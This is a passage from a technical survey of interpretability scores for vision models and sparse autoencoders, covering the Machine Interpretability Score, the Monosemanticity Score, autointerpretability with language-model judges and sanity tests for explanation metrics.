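In two small experiments, Zimmermann and colleagues got mixed results from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), though they conclude that SAEs bring no systematic improvement. On a GoogLeNet layer whose units averaged 0.912, SAEs scored about the same. On a ResNet-50 layer whose units averaged 0.854, all eight SAEs scored higher, at 0.892 to 0.922. These SAEs had ten times as many features as the layer had units.

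This could mean that SAEs help only where units are unclear to begin with. A layer at 0.912 already matches the best model averages in the survey, which leaves little room for improvement. Two layers are too few to confirm this, but the second result is consistent with the forced-choice experiment, in which people understood learned directions better than neurons.

### The elimination shortcut again

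In their appendix, Zimmermann and colleagues list elimination as one of two strategies for the forced-choice task, and their formula includes both. Regrouping its terms separates them:

$$\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-) = \left[s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^-, E^+)\right] + \left[s(q^-, E^-) - s(q^+, E^-)\right]$$

The first bracket measures how much better the strong query matches the strong examples than the weak query does, and the second measures how much better the weak query matches the weak examples than the strong query does. In the corn example the brackets are 0.27 and 0.20, so more than two fifths of the total comes from the bus looking like the cars.

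If arbitrary photographs that resemble both queries equally replace the cobs, the first bracket becomes zero and the second stays at 0.20, which gives σ(0.20 / 0.16) = 0.78. A unit can therefore score 0.78 on a display that contains no information about what activates it.

The numbers in that example are invented, but Colin and colleagues' control experiment shows that the problem occurs with human raters. Its baselines for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 differ by 6.4 points, more than half the range of the 835 averages. The survey ranks ResNet-50 above ViT-B/32, as the raw human scores did, but the two models' human scores tied after a standard correction for elimination.

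The strong correlation with human scores doesn't rule this out, since we would expect it if people and the formula both benefit from the same shortcut. Elimination might also contribute to the negative correlation with accuracy, if it works less well on newer models in general, as it did on ViT-B/32. Researchers could easily check this by computing the second bracket alone for all 835 models and seeing whether it produces the same ranking.

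### Training a model to raise its score

The abstract of the MIS paper opens with "whatever we can measure at scale, we can optimize". In the nine-model study, Zimmermann and colleagues had already proposed using an automatic measure to train more interpretable models. Doing this with the MIS would require a differentiable approximation, because ordinary training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it affects the score, and the choice of top images can change abruptly.

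In their impact statement, the MIS researchers warn that this could lead to models that score very well on the metric but whose workings are still hard to understand. They see a safety risk if people then mistake a high score for transparency.

The ResNet-50 scored higher after one epoch than after a hundred, so rewarding the score during training could keep a network at the stage of detecting colours and simple shapes. Developers would probably notice this, because accuracy would suffer. They might not notice if a network's units became consistent only on the photographs used for scoring. For each unit, the MIS uses the 400 ImageNet training photographs that activate it most and least, about 0.03% of the total, and the unit's behaviour on the rest doesn't affect the score. Training could also raise the score by making the images that activate each unit least look alike, which makes it easier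 to find the right answer by elimination, or by exploiting cases where DreamSim wrongly treats two images as similar.

The improvement could still be real. To check, developers would need a test that wasn't used in training, such as the clicking task.

### Measuring only whether the strong images look alike

An earlier score, the Interpretability Index, avoids elimination because it doesn't use weak examples. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) define it in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* as the average similarity between a unit's five top-activating images.

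Leaving out the weak images makes the index much more sensitive than the MIS to polysemantic units. Suppose that images of the same kind have a similarity of 0.55 and images of different kinds 0.25, and that the weak images all show snow. A unit that responds only to corn then gets an MIS of 0.98. If five of the nine strong examples show corn and four show buses, a corn query still scores 0.95, because both kinds are easy to tell from snow. The index falls from 0.55 to 0.37 when the top five images show three of corn and two of buses, because only four of the ten pairs match.

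However, the evidence that the index agrees with people is much weaker. Klindt and colleagues tested it indirectly, by having LPIPS choose between the query images in the human study's trials. Its agreement with the participants, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, reached 0.71 at best, and only in the earlier layers of a ResNet-50. The simulated choices were often right in nearly every trial, so they couldn't separate good units from very good ones, which is one reason the team preferred the index.

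They used it in an early layer of a network trained on small pictures, to compare neurons with directions found by grouping similar activations. The directions had a higher index than the neurons. In simulated forced-choice trials, the directions' advantage was largest when the team defined similarity by average colour alone, so many of the directions may be cleaner colour detectors.

The index can also be high when it is unclear what a unit responds to. Near-identical photographs of tractors in cornfields would get a very high value, but the unit could be responding to the tractors, the cornfields or something else in the images.

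*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduces separate measures for problems that a single number would combine. "Clarity" is how easy it is to see the common theme of a unit's examples, and "polysemanticity" is whether the examples contain several distinct themes. A unit that responds to both corn and buses and a unit with no theme could both have low clarity, but only the first should count as polysemantic. The other two measures are how similar features are to each other and how redundant a set of features is. All four use vectors that represent the content of the examples.

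SemanticLens reports user studies that test whether its measures of clarity, polysemanticity and similarity match human perception. This is the right check for measures of how a set of examples looks to people, but it is less demanding than the forced-choice task.

### Vision-language models as raters

A vision-language model takes images and text and outputs text, so it can describe a feature as well as score it. Some researchers now use these models alongside human raters or instead of them.

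In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had four people and two AI models rate images that three methods generated for the same 100 DINOv3 features. MACO is a form of feature visualization. DiffExplainer searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce activating images. The team's own method, EnergyDPS, steers a generator directly with the feature's activation. For each feature and method, the raters saw four images without knowing which method had made them, described what they had in common, and rated their clarity from 1 to 4.

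| Method | People | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3-flash-lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

All the raters preferred EnergyDPS, the humans by a wide margin. The humans and GPT-5.4 rated the other two methods almost the same, but Gemini rated MACO 0.67 points higher. A study with Gemini as its only rater would therefore have reported a clear second place that the human ratings don't support. These ratings are also averages over 100 features, and two raters can have the same average while disagreeing about which features are clear. A clarity rating is also only an impression. In Colin and colleagues' study, people were most confident about DINOv2, whose features they were worst at locating.

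Testing the AI's description on new examples avoids this last problem. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, a 2026 paper on models that process images and text together, an AI model receives up to five of a feature's top-activating examples and writes a one-sentence description of them. It then receives new examples, some that activate the feature and some chosen at random, and marks those that fit the description. The result is an F1 score, which is high only if the model marks most of the activating examples and few of the random ones.

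In early results, adding heatmaps typically raised F1 by about 0.2. This may overstate how much they improve the description, because the model also gets heatmaps when it checks the new examples, and they may look different where the feature is inactive. Random examples are also easy to reject, so "food" would score almost as well as "corn" if few of the random pictures show food. The instructions also require a specific, unhedged description, so the model will produce a confident sentence even for a feature with no pattern.

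Chiaburu and colleagues have the model Gemma4-12b write an explanation of a feature and use it to estimate how strongly the feature responds to other images. They then compare the estimates with the real activations. They applied this method and a monosemanticity score to a DINO model, using a dataset of bird photographs. The score is meant to show whether a unit responds to only one kind of thing.

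Both scores were highest in layers before the last one. This fits the drop at the end of the network in the MIS survey, and suggests that Colin and colleagues, who tested only final representations, may have tested their models where features are less interpretable. But the two scores gave opposite results on whether sparse autoencoders help. In every layer, the SAE's features did better than the raw activations when Gemma was the judge, but worse on monosemanticity.

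## Scores computed from the features themselves

The Gemma test and the monosemanticity score gave opposite results for the same DINO model. Researchers compute both from a sparse autoencoder's features, without human raters. The simplest scores of this kind aren't meant to measure meaning.

### Reconstruction, sparsity and the dictionary

Chiaburu and colleagues trained 27 SAEs with 12,288 features each and calculated five numbers that describe how well an SAE reproduces activations and how its dictionary is laid out:

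| Number | What it measures | Range over the 27 SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| R² | Share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces | 0.89 to 0.99 |
| Sparsity | Share of features active on a patch (so a lower value is sparser) | 0.008 to 0.50 |
| Coherence | Cosine similarity of the two most similar directions in the dictionary | 0.21 to 1.00 |
| Connectivity | Share of feature pairs that are ever active in the same image | 0.56 to 1.00 |
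| OOD score | How far the average direction is from the nearest real patch activation | 0.59 to 0.87 |

In the toy layer of the first section, the directions for fur and corn were the most similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.8, so the coherence would be 0.8. A dictionary of 12,288 features has about 75 million pairs, and a single duplicated feature raises the coherence to 1.00. Connectivity is nearly as crude, because one photograph of a tractor in a cornfield is enough to connect the features for wheels and corn. Perfectly clear features for wheels and corn would therefore also give a value near 1, which Chiaburu and colleagues read as a first sign that the features are polysemantic.

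R² measures reconstruction, so a high score shows that the features together preserve the information in the activation, but any individual feature can still be wrong or meaningless. When the toy SAE received a patch with a wheel and some fur, it output corn even though it reconstructed the activation perfectly.

### The Monosemanticity Score

Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, introduced a score in 2025 that does look at the images. It resembles the Interpretability Index, which averages the similarity of a unit's top five images, but it uses every image in a dataset and gives more weight to those that activate the feature strongly:

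$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m}$$

Here *a_n* is the feature's activation on image *n*, rescaled so that its lowest value in the dataset is 0 and its highest is 1. The similarity *s_nm* of images *n* and *m* comes from a separate image model, the outside encoder. Pach and colleagues normally use DINOv2 for this.

Take four photographs. Two show corn and have rescaled activations of 1 and 0.8, one shows a bus and has 0.5, and one shows snow and has 0. Suppose the corn pictures have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.2 to the bus. The snow picture drops out, because its weight is zero, and the score is

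$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 + 1 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.2}{1 \times 0.8 + 1 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.82}{1.7} \approx 0.48$$

If the bus didn't activate the feature at all, only the two corn pictures would count and the score would be 0.8.

To check the score against human judgment, Pach and colleagues showed crowd workers the 16 top-activating images of each of two features and asked which set looked more similar and focused on the same thing. They collected three answers to each of 1,000 questions from 71 participants. The majority chose the feature with the higher score 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 56.6% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and rose to 100% when they differed by 0.8 or more.

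The 82.8% figure probably overstates how often people would agree with the score in everyday use, because the researchers spread the questions fairly evenly over small and large differences in score. The scores of one SAE's features typically have a standard deviation below 0.2, so two features picked at random will usually have fairly close scores. According to an appendix in the preprint of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), people agreed with the score 66% of the time for differences of 0.1 to 0.2, and 71% for 0.2 to 0.3. People also judged only whether images look alike, which is easier than predicting how the feature will respond to the next image.

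Pach and colleagues found far higher scores for SAE features than for neurons. In the last layer of CLIP, the best neuron scored 0.01, while the best feature of an SAE with the same number of units scored 0.82. Sparser SAEs scored higher but reconstructed the activations less accurately. With one active feature per image, the average score was 0.37 and R² was 31%, while with 50 they were 0.07 and 75%.

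The formula itself accounts for part of the gap between neurons and features, though. A neuron usually has some value for every picture, and rescaling puts an ordinary picture somewhere in the middle of the range from 0 to 1. With tens of thousands of pictures, the ordinary ones outweigh the few at the top, and the score ends up close to the average similarity of any two pictures. The neurons in CLIP's last layer all score about 0.0135, with a standard deviation of 0.0002. Even a neuron whose top hundred pictures all showed corn would hardly score higher than the rest. This is defensible, since a unit that varies on everything isn't about one thing, but it means the score can't be used to distinguish clear neurons from unclear ones.

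### The outside encoder

The preprint's appendix also reports scores for the same CLIP units with a smaller CLIP model, instead of DINOv2, as the outside encoder. Changing only the encoder raises the neurons' average from 0.0135 to 0.48, and the features' average for one of the better SAEs on the last layer from 0.23 to 0.62.

Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, trace this to the way encoders arrange images. CLIP's vectors lie in a narrow cone, so two arbitrary images have an average similarity of 0.52. The average is 0.33 for BLIP2, another model of images and text, and 0.07 for DINOv3. When they scored the same SAEs with each of the three as the outside encoder, the scores followed the same order.

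Much of the discrepancy in the CLIP example disappears when the neurons' score is treated as a baseline, as in the correction for guessing in the forced-choice task. With DINOv2, the SAE features cover (0.23 − 0.0135) / (1 − 0.0135), or 22%, of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score. With CLIP, they cover (0.62 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48), or 27%. So the advantage of SAE features is similar for the two encoders here, even though their raw scores are very different. A raw score of 0.5 therefore means very little unless the encoder and its baseline are known.

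### Scoring a feature by its company

Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that doesn't need an outside encoder. For each image, their method lists the SAE features whose activation is above their own average in the training data. It then takes up to 1,000 pairs of images that activate the feature being scored and calculates the intersection over union of each pair's lists, the measure Network Dissection applies to pixels. The average over the pairs is the Tversky Monosemanticity Score.

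The score is based on the idea that a feature for one thing tends to be active alongside similar features in different images. If two photographs of corn cobs have the lists of active features "corn, yellow, leaves" and "corn, yellow, plate", they share two of four features and score 0.5. If a muddled feature is active on both a cob and a bus, and the lists are "muddled, yellow, leaves" and "muddled, road, wheels", the pair shares one of five features and scores 0.2.

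That is often true of objects and less often of colours or shapes. A feature that detects yellow anywhere would be active on cobs, taxis and lemons, so it would get a low score even though people would understand it immediately. The score also depends on how sparse the SAE is. Suppose two images share only the feature being scored. If each has ten active features, the pair scores 1/19, or 0.05, and if each has 64, it scores 1/127, or 0.008. In one of their two SAE designs, Filus and Pokuciński found higher scores with ten active features, but this arithmetic may explain some of the increase.

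The rank correlation between the features' new scores and their Monosemanticity Scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.93 across 54 SAEs. It was mostly above 0.75 for DINOv3, whose vectors are the most evenly spread, and lowest for some of the CLIP SAEs.

Filus and Pokuciński tested their score without human raters. They trained a linear classifier on each SAE's features, set the features that mattered most for a class to zero, and measured how much accuracy on that class fell. With four features removed, the drop across 18 CLIP SAEs correlated at 0.86 with the new score and at 0.65 with the Monosemanticity Score. For DINOv3, the two correlations were about equal (0.88 and 0.89). These results don't establish that coherent features are more useful for controlling the model, because the SAEs also differ in sparsity. Both scores tend to be higher in sparser SAEs, and removing one feature is likely to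 reduce accuracy more when an SAE uses only ten to describe each image.

### Predicting activations from captions

The Gemma test is the autointerpretability score, which measures how well an explanation of a feature predicts the feature's activations. Researchers developed it for language models, and Chiaburu and colleagues adapted it to images by turning them into text.

They divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid, and the model LLaVA 1.5 writes a caption about the texture, shapes and colours in each square. For each feature, they take the ten images with the highest average activation. Gemma, which is never given the images themselves, receives the captions of five of these, along with the feature's activation in each square on a scale from 0 to 10, and states the common concept in one sentence. It then receives that sentence and the captions of ten other images, the remaining five from the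 top ten and five chosen at random, and predicts the activation in all 160 squares. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations.

An explanation can score well even if it doesn't fit some of the squares that activate the feature. In one published example, the squares given to Gemma included grass with an activation of 5, a leaf with 6, a bird's wing with 3 and a cloudy sky with 6. Gemma's explanation was that the feature responds to green vegetation. This doesn't account for the sky, yet the predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.76.

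The captions carry some information about the activations. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions at random, the average score for one SAE fell from 0.35 to −0.01. A bigger language model made little difference, since versions of Gemma 4 with 4, 12 and 26 billion parameters all gave scores between 0.33 and 0.35.

### Twenty-seven combinations

The main experiment combined three types of SAE, three image models (DINOv2, a supervised vision transformer and SigLIP) and three datasets (bird photographs, part of ImageNet and Caltech 101). The "vanilla" SAE sets negative values to zero and adds a penalty on the total activation. The TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of the largest values. The third type, based on the matching pursuit algorithm, picks the direction that best fits the activation, subtracts it, and repeats this 100 times on what is left.

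| SAE type | Active features per patch | R² | Autointerpretability score | Monosemanticity Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | about 6,100 | 0.93–0.99 | 0.15–0.35 | 0.003–0.106 |
| TopK | about 2,400 | 0.90–0.99 | 0.02–0.16 | 0.002–0.058 |
| Matching pursuit | 100 | 0.89–0.99 | 0.28–0.43 | 0.0004–0.015 |

All 27 SAEs reconstructed the activations well, but their average autointerpretability scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Chiaburu and colleagues found no correlation between this score and the Monosemanticity Score, and they conclude that no single score of this kind is enough to verify that an SAE is interpretable.

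Only three pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and they were the pairs among sparsity, coherence and the OOD score. Sparser SAEs had more coherent dictionaries, which surprised the researchers because the theory behind SAEs calls for sparse features and nearly perpendicular directions. But sparsity takes only three distinct values in the table, one for each type of SAE, so a correlation with it mostly compares three designs.

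The vanilla SAEs' coherence scores also look odd, because they are the same on all three datasets: 0.3146 for DINOv2 and 0.2111 for both of the other models. Dictionaries that had adapted to birds and to household objects would be unlikely to match to four decimal places. Random directions would give about 0.29 in DINOv2's 384 dimensions and 0.21 in the other models' 768, so these dictionaries probably stayed close to their random starting values. An SAE can still reach a high R² that way, because with 6,100 active features, almost any set of directions can describe a few hundred numbers.

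The TopK SAEs have a milder form of the same problem, as they also have more active features than the activation has dimensions. Only the nine matching-pursuit SAEs come close to having just a few features active at a time, as SAEs are usually meant to, and they have the best autointerpretability scores. The low scores of the others are weak evidence about the SAEs that other researchers use, which have fewer active features. Colin and colleagues, for example, kept 38 features active, and Pach and colleagues usually kept about 20.

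### Is the missing correlation real?

Chiaburu and colleagues calculate the Monosemanticity Score by dividing by the number of image pairs instead of the sum of the weights. The preprint gives the same formula, but its reported scores reach 1.00, which that formula can't produce for a feature that is inactive on most images. In the example with corn, the bus and snow, there are six pairs. The feature that also responds to the bus therefore scores 0.82 / 6, or 0.14, while the cleaner feature, which responds only to corn, scores lower, at 0.64 / 6, or 0.11.

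In a large dataset, the two formulas give very different scores. If a feature is fully active on ten out of a thousand images, and those ten have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, it scores 0.9 with the final formula and 0.00008 with the other. The other formula therefore gives sparse SAEs low scores whatever their features represent. This is a likely reason why the matching-pursuit SAEs come last on the Monosemanticity Score and first on autointerpretability. It also weakens the earlier finding that raw DINO units are more monosemantic than SAE features, since raw units are active on more images.

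The outside encoder also changes with the model being scored. The supervised transformer's features are scored using SigLIP, DINOv2's using the supervised transformer, and SigLIP's using DINOv2. For every SAE type and dataset, the supervised transformer has the highest Monosemanticity Score and SigLIP the lowest. This ranking may reflect the models, but it could also arise from differences in how much similarity each outside encoder gives to any two images.

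Even with a sound formula, the comparison would be between averages for each SAE, which can't show whether the two scores agree on individual features. The published averages have a correlation of about −0.33. Treating the 27 SAEs as independent gives a 95% interval from −0.63 to 0.05, so a substantial negative relationship is possible. Within one SAE, the features with the most similar images could also be the easiest to predict, while differences in sparsity and encoder between SAEs hide this pattern in the averages. Calculating the correlation feature by feature, as Filus and Pokuciński did for their score, would show whether the two scores agree.

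An average score also depends on which features it includes. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found that in SAEs for language models, the features accounting for most of the activation were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active features supplied 7.8% of the activation on a given input, and in some SAEs they supplied more than 30%. A plain average over thousands of features gives those ten almost no weight. Chiaburu and colleagues calculate the autointerpretability score only for the 200 features with the highest average activation, so if vision SAEs behave similarly, their averages cover features that are harder to interpret than most.

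#### Whose fault is a low score?

Captions lose information. A square in the 4 × 4 grid is 56 pixels wide and can cut an object in half, and a caption about colours and textures may leave out the curve or spacing that the feature responds to. Gemma's explanations mostly used generic words. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that errors can build up from the captions to the explanation to the predictions, so a low score may not be caused by the SAE. They suggest giving the images directly to a vision-language model, which would remove one source of error.

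Their user study can't settle the matter. It covered two features of a matching-pursuit SAE, one for branches and one for water, and 16 of the 21 participants gave usable answers. Participants saw five images with the activation in each square marked as low, medium or high, described the concept, and then marked the squares of ten new images. Gemma scored higher than the average participant on both features (0.66 against 0.51 for branches, 0.88 against 0.63 for water), even though it was given only captions.

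Across the 14 images that allowed a comparison, Gemma's scores and the participants' scores had a correlation of 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The interval is wide, but the bigger limitation is that the comparison is between images, not features, so it shows only that Gemma and people tend to find the same images difficult. Showing that people understand high-scoring features more easily than low-scoring ones would have required many features, including bad ones, and the study had only two, both with obvious themes.

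The comparison between SAE features and raw DINO units is also incomplete. In the earliest layer tested, 181 of the 200 raw units had no autointerpretability score because their real and predicted activations were all zero. The other 19 averaged 0.297, nearly the same as the 0.299 for SAE features.

### Tuning an SAE to the score

The choice of score already affects how researchers build SAEs. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) adds a penalty to the training of TopK SAEs. The reconstruction error in an ordinary TopK SAE doesn't penalize a feature for being moderately active on images where it falls just outside the top k. One version of the penalty pushes these discarded values towards zero, and the other concentrates the activation on fewer features.

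The researchers tried several strengths of the penalty and kept the one that raised the average Monosemanticity Score most without making reconstruction worse. With 32 active features and ImageNet photographs, the first version raised the score from 0.346 to 0.474 for a supervised vision transformer, from 0.498 to 0.526 for CLIP, and from 0.586 to 0.594 for SigLIP 2.

CLIP is both the model under study and the encoder used to measure how similar images are. The test is therefore partly circular, because images that strongly activate the same feature tend to be close together in CLIP's activation space. The comparison between SAEs trained with and without the penalty is still fair in the sense that both are scored with the same encoder. But the penalty would also count as a success if it grouped images that are similar only in CLIP's activation space.

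Jacquier and colleagues also run a check that uses labels. For each feature, they find the most common ImageNet class among the images that activate it and calculate that class's share. With the penalty, the average share rose from 0.24 to 0.38 for the supervised transformer and from 0.22 to 0.28 for CLIP. The gains in monosemanticity mostly persisted when SAEs trained on ImageNet processed photographs from another dataset. The penalty evidently makes features more selective, and the effect doesn't depend on one encoder's measure of similarity or on one dataset.

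Selective features aren't necessarily easier to understand. A feature for dogs in general has a low class share because ImageNet divides dogs into many breeds. Splitting it into one feature per breed would raise the share but make the features harder for most people to name. If the Monosemanticity Score and the autointerpretability score are unrelated, choosing the penalty by the Monosemanticity Score gives no reason to expect better explanations. Researchers could test whether higher-scoring features are easier to understand using Jacquier and colleagues' pairs of SAEs, which differ only in the penalty. They could give people the clicking task on both SAEs in a pair and see whether people are better at locating the features of the one with the higher score.

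## Testing the scores where the right answer is known

Checking a score against people takes many participants, and their answers are noisy. An easier check is to set up a case where the right answer is known and see whether the score gives the expected result. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues did this for scores that measure how well a label describes a unit.

### Two lists and a formula

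Nearly all of these scores compare two lists of numbers with one entry per image. One list contains the unit's activations. The other records whether each image contains the thing the label names, according to annotators, crowd workers or another model. A metric is the formula that turns the two lists into one number. Network Dissection also works this way, but with one entry per pixel. Oikarinen and colleagues expressed 18 metrics in this form, covering evaluations from 19 studies.

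This makes it possible to test the formula separately from the labels. Their example is a unit that is active only for pets. The test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so the unit is active on the first three. If *n_active* is the number of images that activate the unit, *n_label* the number that have the label, and *n_both* the number for which both are true, then

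$$\text{recall} = \frac{n_{\text{both}}}{n_{\text{active}}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{n_{\text{both}}}{n_{\text{label}}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,n_{\text{both}}}{n_{\text{active}} + n_{\text{label}}}$$

Intersection over union (IoU), the Network Dissection score, is *n_both* / (*n_active* + *n_label* − *n_both*).

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
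| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", and precision does the same for "dog" and "cat". Of the three, only IoU singles out the right label. (The paper treats the label as a prediction of the unit's activity. Studies that treat the unit as a detector for the label use the names "recall" and "precision" the other way round.)

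### Removing labels and adding false ones

The two tests apply this idea to any unit whose correct label is known. The Missing Labels test removes the label from a random half of the images that have it. This makes the label too narrow, like "dog" for the pets unit, so the score should fall. The Extra Labels test adds the label to random images until twice as many have it. This makes the label too broad, like "animal", so the score should also fall. Oikarinen and colleagues count a fall only if it is more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a metric passes if this happens for more than 90% of units.

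Suppose that 10 of 10,000 images show corn and that a unit is active on exactly those 10. The metrics then come out as follows:

| Metric | Correct label | 5 labels removed | 10 false labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

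With the false labels, half of the images labelled "corn" contain no corn. Recall stays at 1 because every image that activates the unit still has the label. Accuracy, the share of images on which the unit and the label agree, is still 9,990 / 10,000, or 0.999. F1 falls to 2 × 10 / (10 + 20), or 0.67, and IoU falls to 10 / 20, or 0.5.

AUC is the probability that the label ranks a random image that activates the unit above a random image that doesn't, with ties counting as half. It hardly changes because only 10 of the 9,990 inactive images have a false label. If corn were common, the same damage would lower both scores much more. With 4,000 corn images and 4,000 false labels, accuracy would drop to 0.6 and AUC to 0.67.

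So most of the failures happen because the concepts are rare, which they usually are. Each ImageNet class makes up 0.1% of the images, as in the example, and SAE designers want each feature to be active on few inputs.

Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on units from image and language models in eight settings, and also on simulated units that match a concept perfectly. Five metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all cut-offs). Recall and AUC failed the Extra Labels test. Precision failed the Missing Labels test, as did the difference between a unit's average activation with and without the concept. Accuracy failed both. CLIP-Dissect's score was borderline because it passes only with some settings and fails when λ is small.

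These passes are based on averages over the eight settings. In the last layer of a network trained to recognise scenes, removing half the labels lowered F1 and IoU for only 57% of units.

Random false labels are also artificial mistakes, since a person is more likely to write "dog" for a unit that detects one breed. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the Extra Labels test on ImageNet with real broader categories. The five metrics still passed and recall still failed completely. AUC did better than with random labels, but its score fell for only 52% of units.

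### Sampling can spoil a good metric

Correlation passes when the images are a random sample, but it fails the Extra Labels test when half of the images come from the unit's top-activating ones and the other half are random. Many studies sample this way to save effort.

Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 images of each kind. In the corn example, the chance that 25 random images include any of the ten false labels is about 2.5%, so the score almost never changes. Chiaburu and colleagues' autointerpretability score similarly uses five top images and five random ones, so an explanation that is far too broad could score well.

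Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a cruder problem in a language-model benchmark that used this kind of sampling. A rule that ignored the explanation and predicted activity on the first five texts listed scored 0.227, while GPT-4's predictions scored 0.160.

Showing raters only top-activating images is the extreme version. The score is then recall, the share of active images that have the label. The label "animal" would get a perfect score for the pets unit, even though it is too broad. The method is popular partly because it takes little work.

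### What this means for the forced-choice task

Oikarinen and colleagues class the forced-choice task from the nine-model study as approximately AUC. The reference photographs take the place of a written label, and the participant chooses the query image that fits them better. A participant who wrongly concludes that the corn unit detects food in general will still choose the sweetcorn over the bus. The mistake can make them choose wrongly only if the weak query also shows food.

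This problem is separate from the elimination shortcut, and it affects people who have learned something from the strong examples. The Machine Interpretability Score simulates the same task, so it has the same weakness.

The match with AUC is loose, because the task takes its queries from the ends of the unit's range instead of from all images. The task also rates units, while the two tests were designed for labels. Participants can reach high accuracy with only a vague idea of what the unit detects, because an overly broad guess lowers their accuracy very little. This holds for any model, so the weakness doesn't obviously favour one model over another. A vague idea would lower accuracy more if the weak queries resembled the strong ones.

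### Units with a known function

Passing both tests shows only that a metric responds to two kinds of damage. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested whether metrics score right labels above wrong ones. They mostly used units from the last layer of a classifier, where training fixes what each unit should detect. They scored every pairing of a unit with a label, so 1,000 units and 1,000 labels give a million pairs, of which 1,000 are right. The result is 1 if every right pair scores higher than every wrong one, and close to 0 if the scores are random.

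| Metric | Average over ten settings | ImageNet classes only | With 400 broader categories added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| AUC | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Recall | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Correlation, half top-activating images | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.44 |

Correlation does best on average. The last two columns come from the same vision transformer and show why a test needs plausible wrong answers. When the labels are 1,000 separate classes, every metric in the table is nearly perfect. When the researchers add units and labels for broader categories, recall's performance drops sharply, because a broad label gets a perfect recall score for every unit that represents a narrower category within it.

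Cosine similarity does almost as well as correlation but has a serious flaw. Adding 1 to all of a unit's activations can sharply lower cosine similarity, even though this makes no important difference to the network, since the next layer can subtract the 1. In a network trained on bird attributes, the score fell from 0.90 to 0.04 according to the paper's table (the text gives 0.99 and 0.01), while the other metrics stayed the same. Correlation avoids the problem by subtracting the average first.

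Correlation does better than F1 and IoU, perhaps because it keeps the strength of each activation, while they need a cut-off and no single cut-off suits every unit. However, units in the last layer are unusually clean. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that hidden units may differ systematically, so the exact ranking of the scores is less certain for hidden units, which researchers most want to explain.

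The older labelling methods did badly when Oikarinen and colleagues applied correlation to hidden units. In an automatic comparison in their crowdsourcing work, with SigLIP supplying the labels, Network Dissection's names had an average correlation of 0.12 with the units of a ResNet-50 and 0.03 with those of a ViT-B. Adding logical formulas raised this only to 0.14 and 0.05. Part of the reason is that Network Dissection's labels lack animal species, which matter in late layers of ImageNet models. The method is also designed for a map of activations, and the ViT-B units had only one value per image.

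### Matching groups of features to attributes

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), Klotz, Dantas and colleagues use F1 to judge whole SAEs. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on the image summaries produced by CLIP and DINOv2. The images came from CUB, a set of bird photographs with 312 annotated attributes such as "striped breast", and from COCO, a set of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object.

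An SAE may split one attribute over several features, so matching each attribute to a single feature can understate what the SAE has learned. Klotz and colleagues therefore match each attribute to a small group of features, which counts as active if any of its features is active. They pick the feature that best fits the attribute, set aside the images it covers, and add the feature that best fits the rest. They stop at three features, or earlier if F1 no longer improves.

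Suppose 100 photographs show corn. One feature is active on 60 of them and on no other photographs, for an F1 of 120 / 160, or 0.75. Another is active on 30 of the remaining corn photographs and on 5 photographs without corn. Together they cover 90 corn photographs with 5 errors, and F1 rises to 180 / 195, or 0.92. The researchers prefer a version that gives more weight to avoiding errors than to coverage when choosing features, because adding a feature can cover missed photographs but can't remove false alarms.

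Groups of features fitted the annotations better than single features for every type of SAE. But a larger dictionary contains more candidates that fit by chance, and an untrained SAE's score rose steadily with its size. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. Most of the scores in earlier sections lack this baseline.

### Changing one thing in the picture

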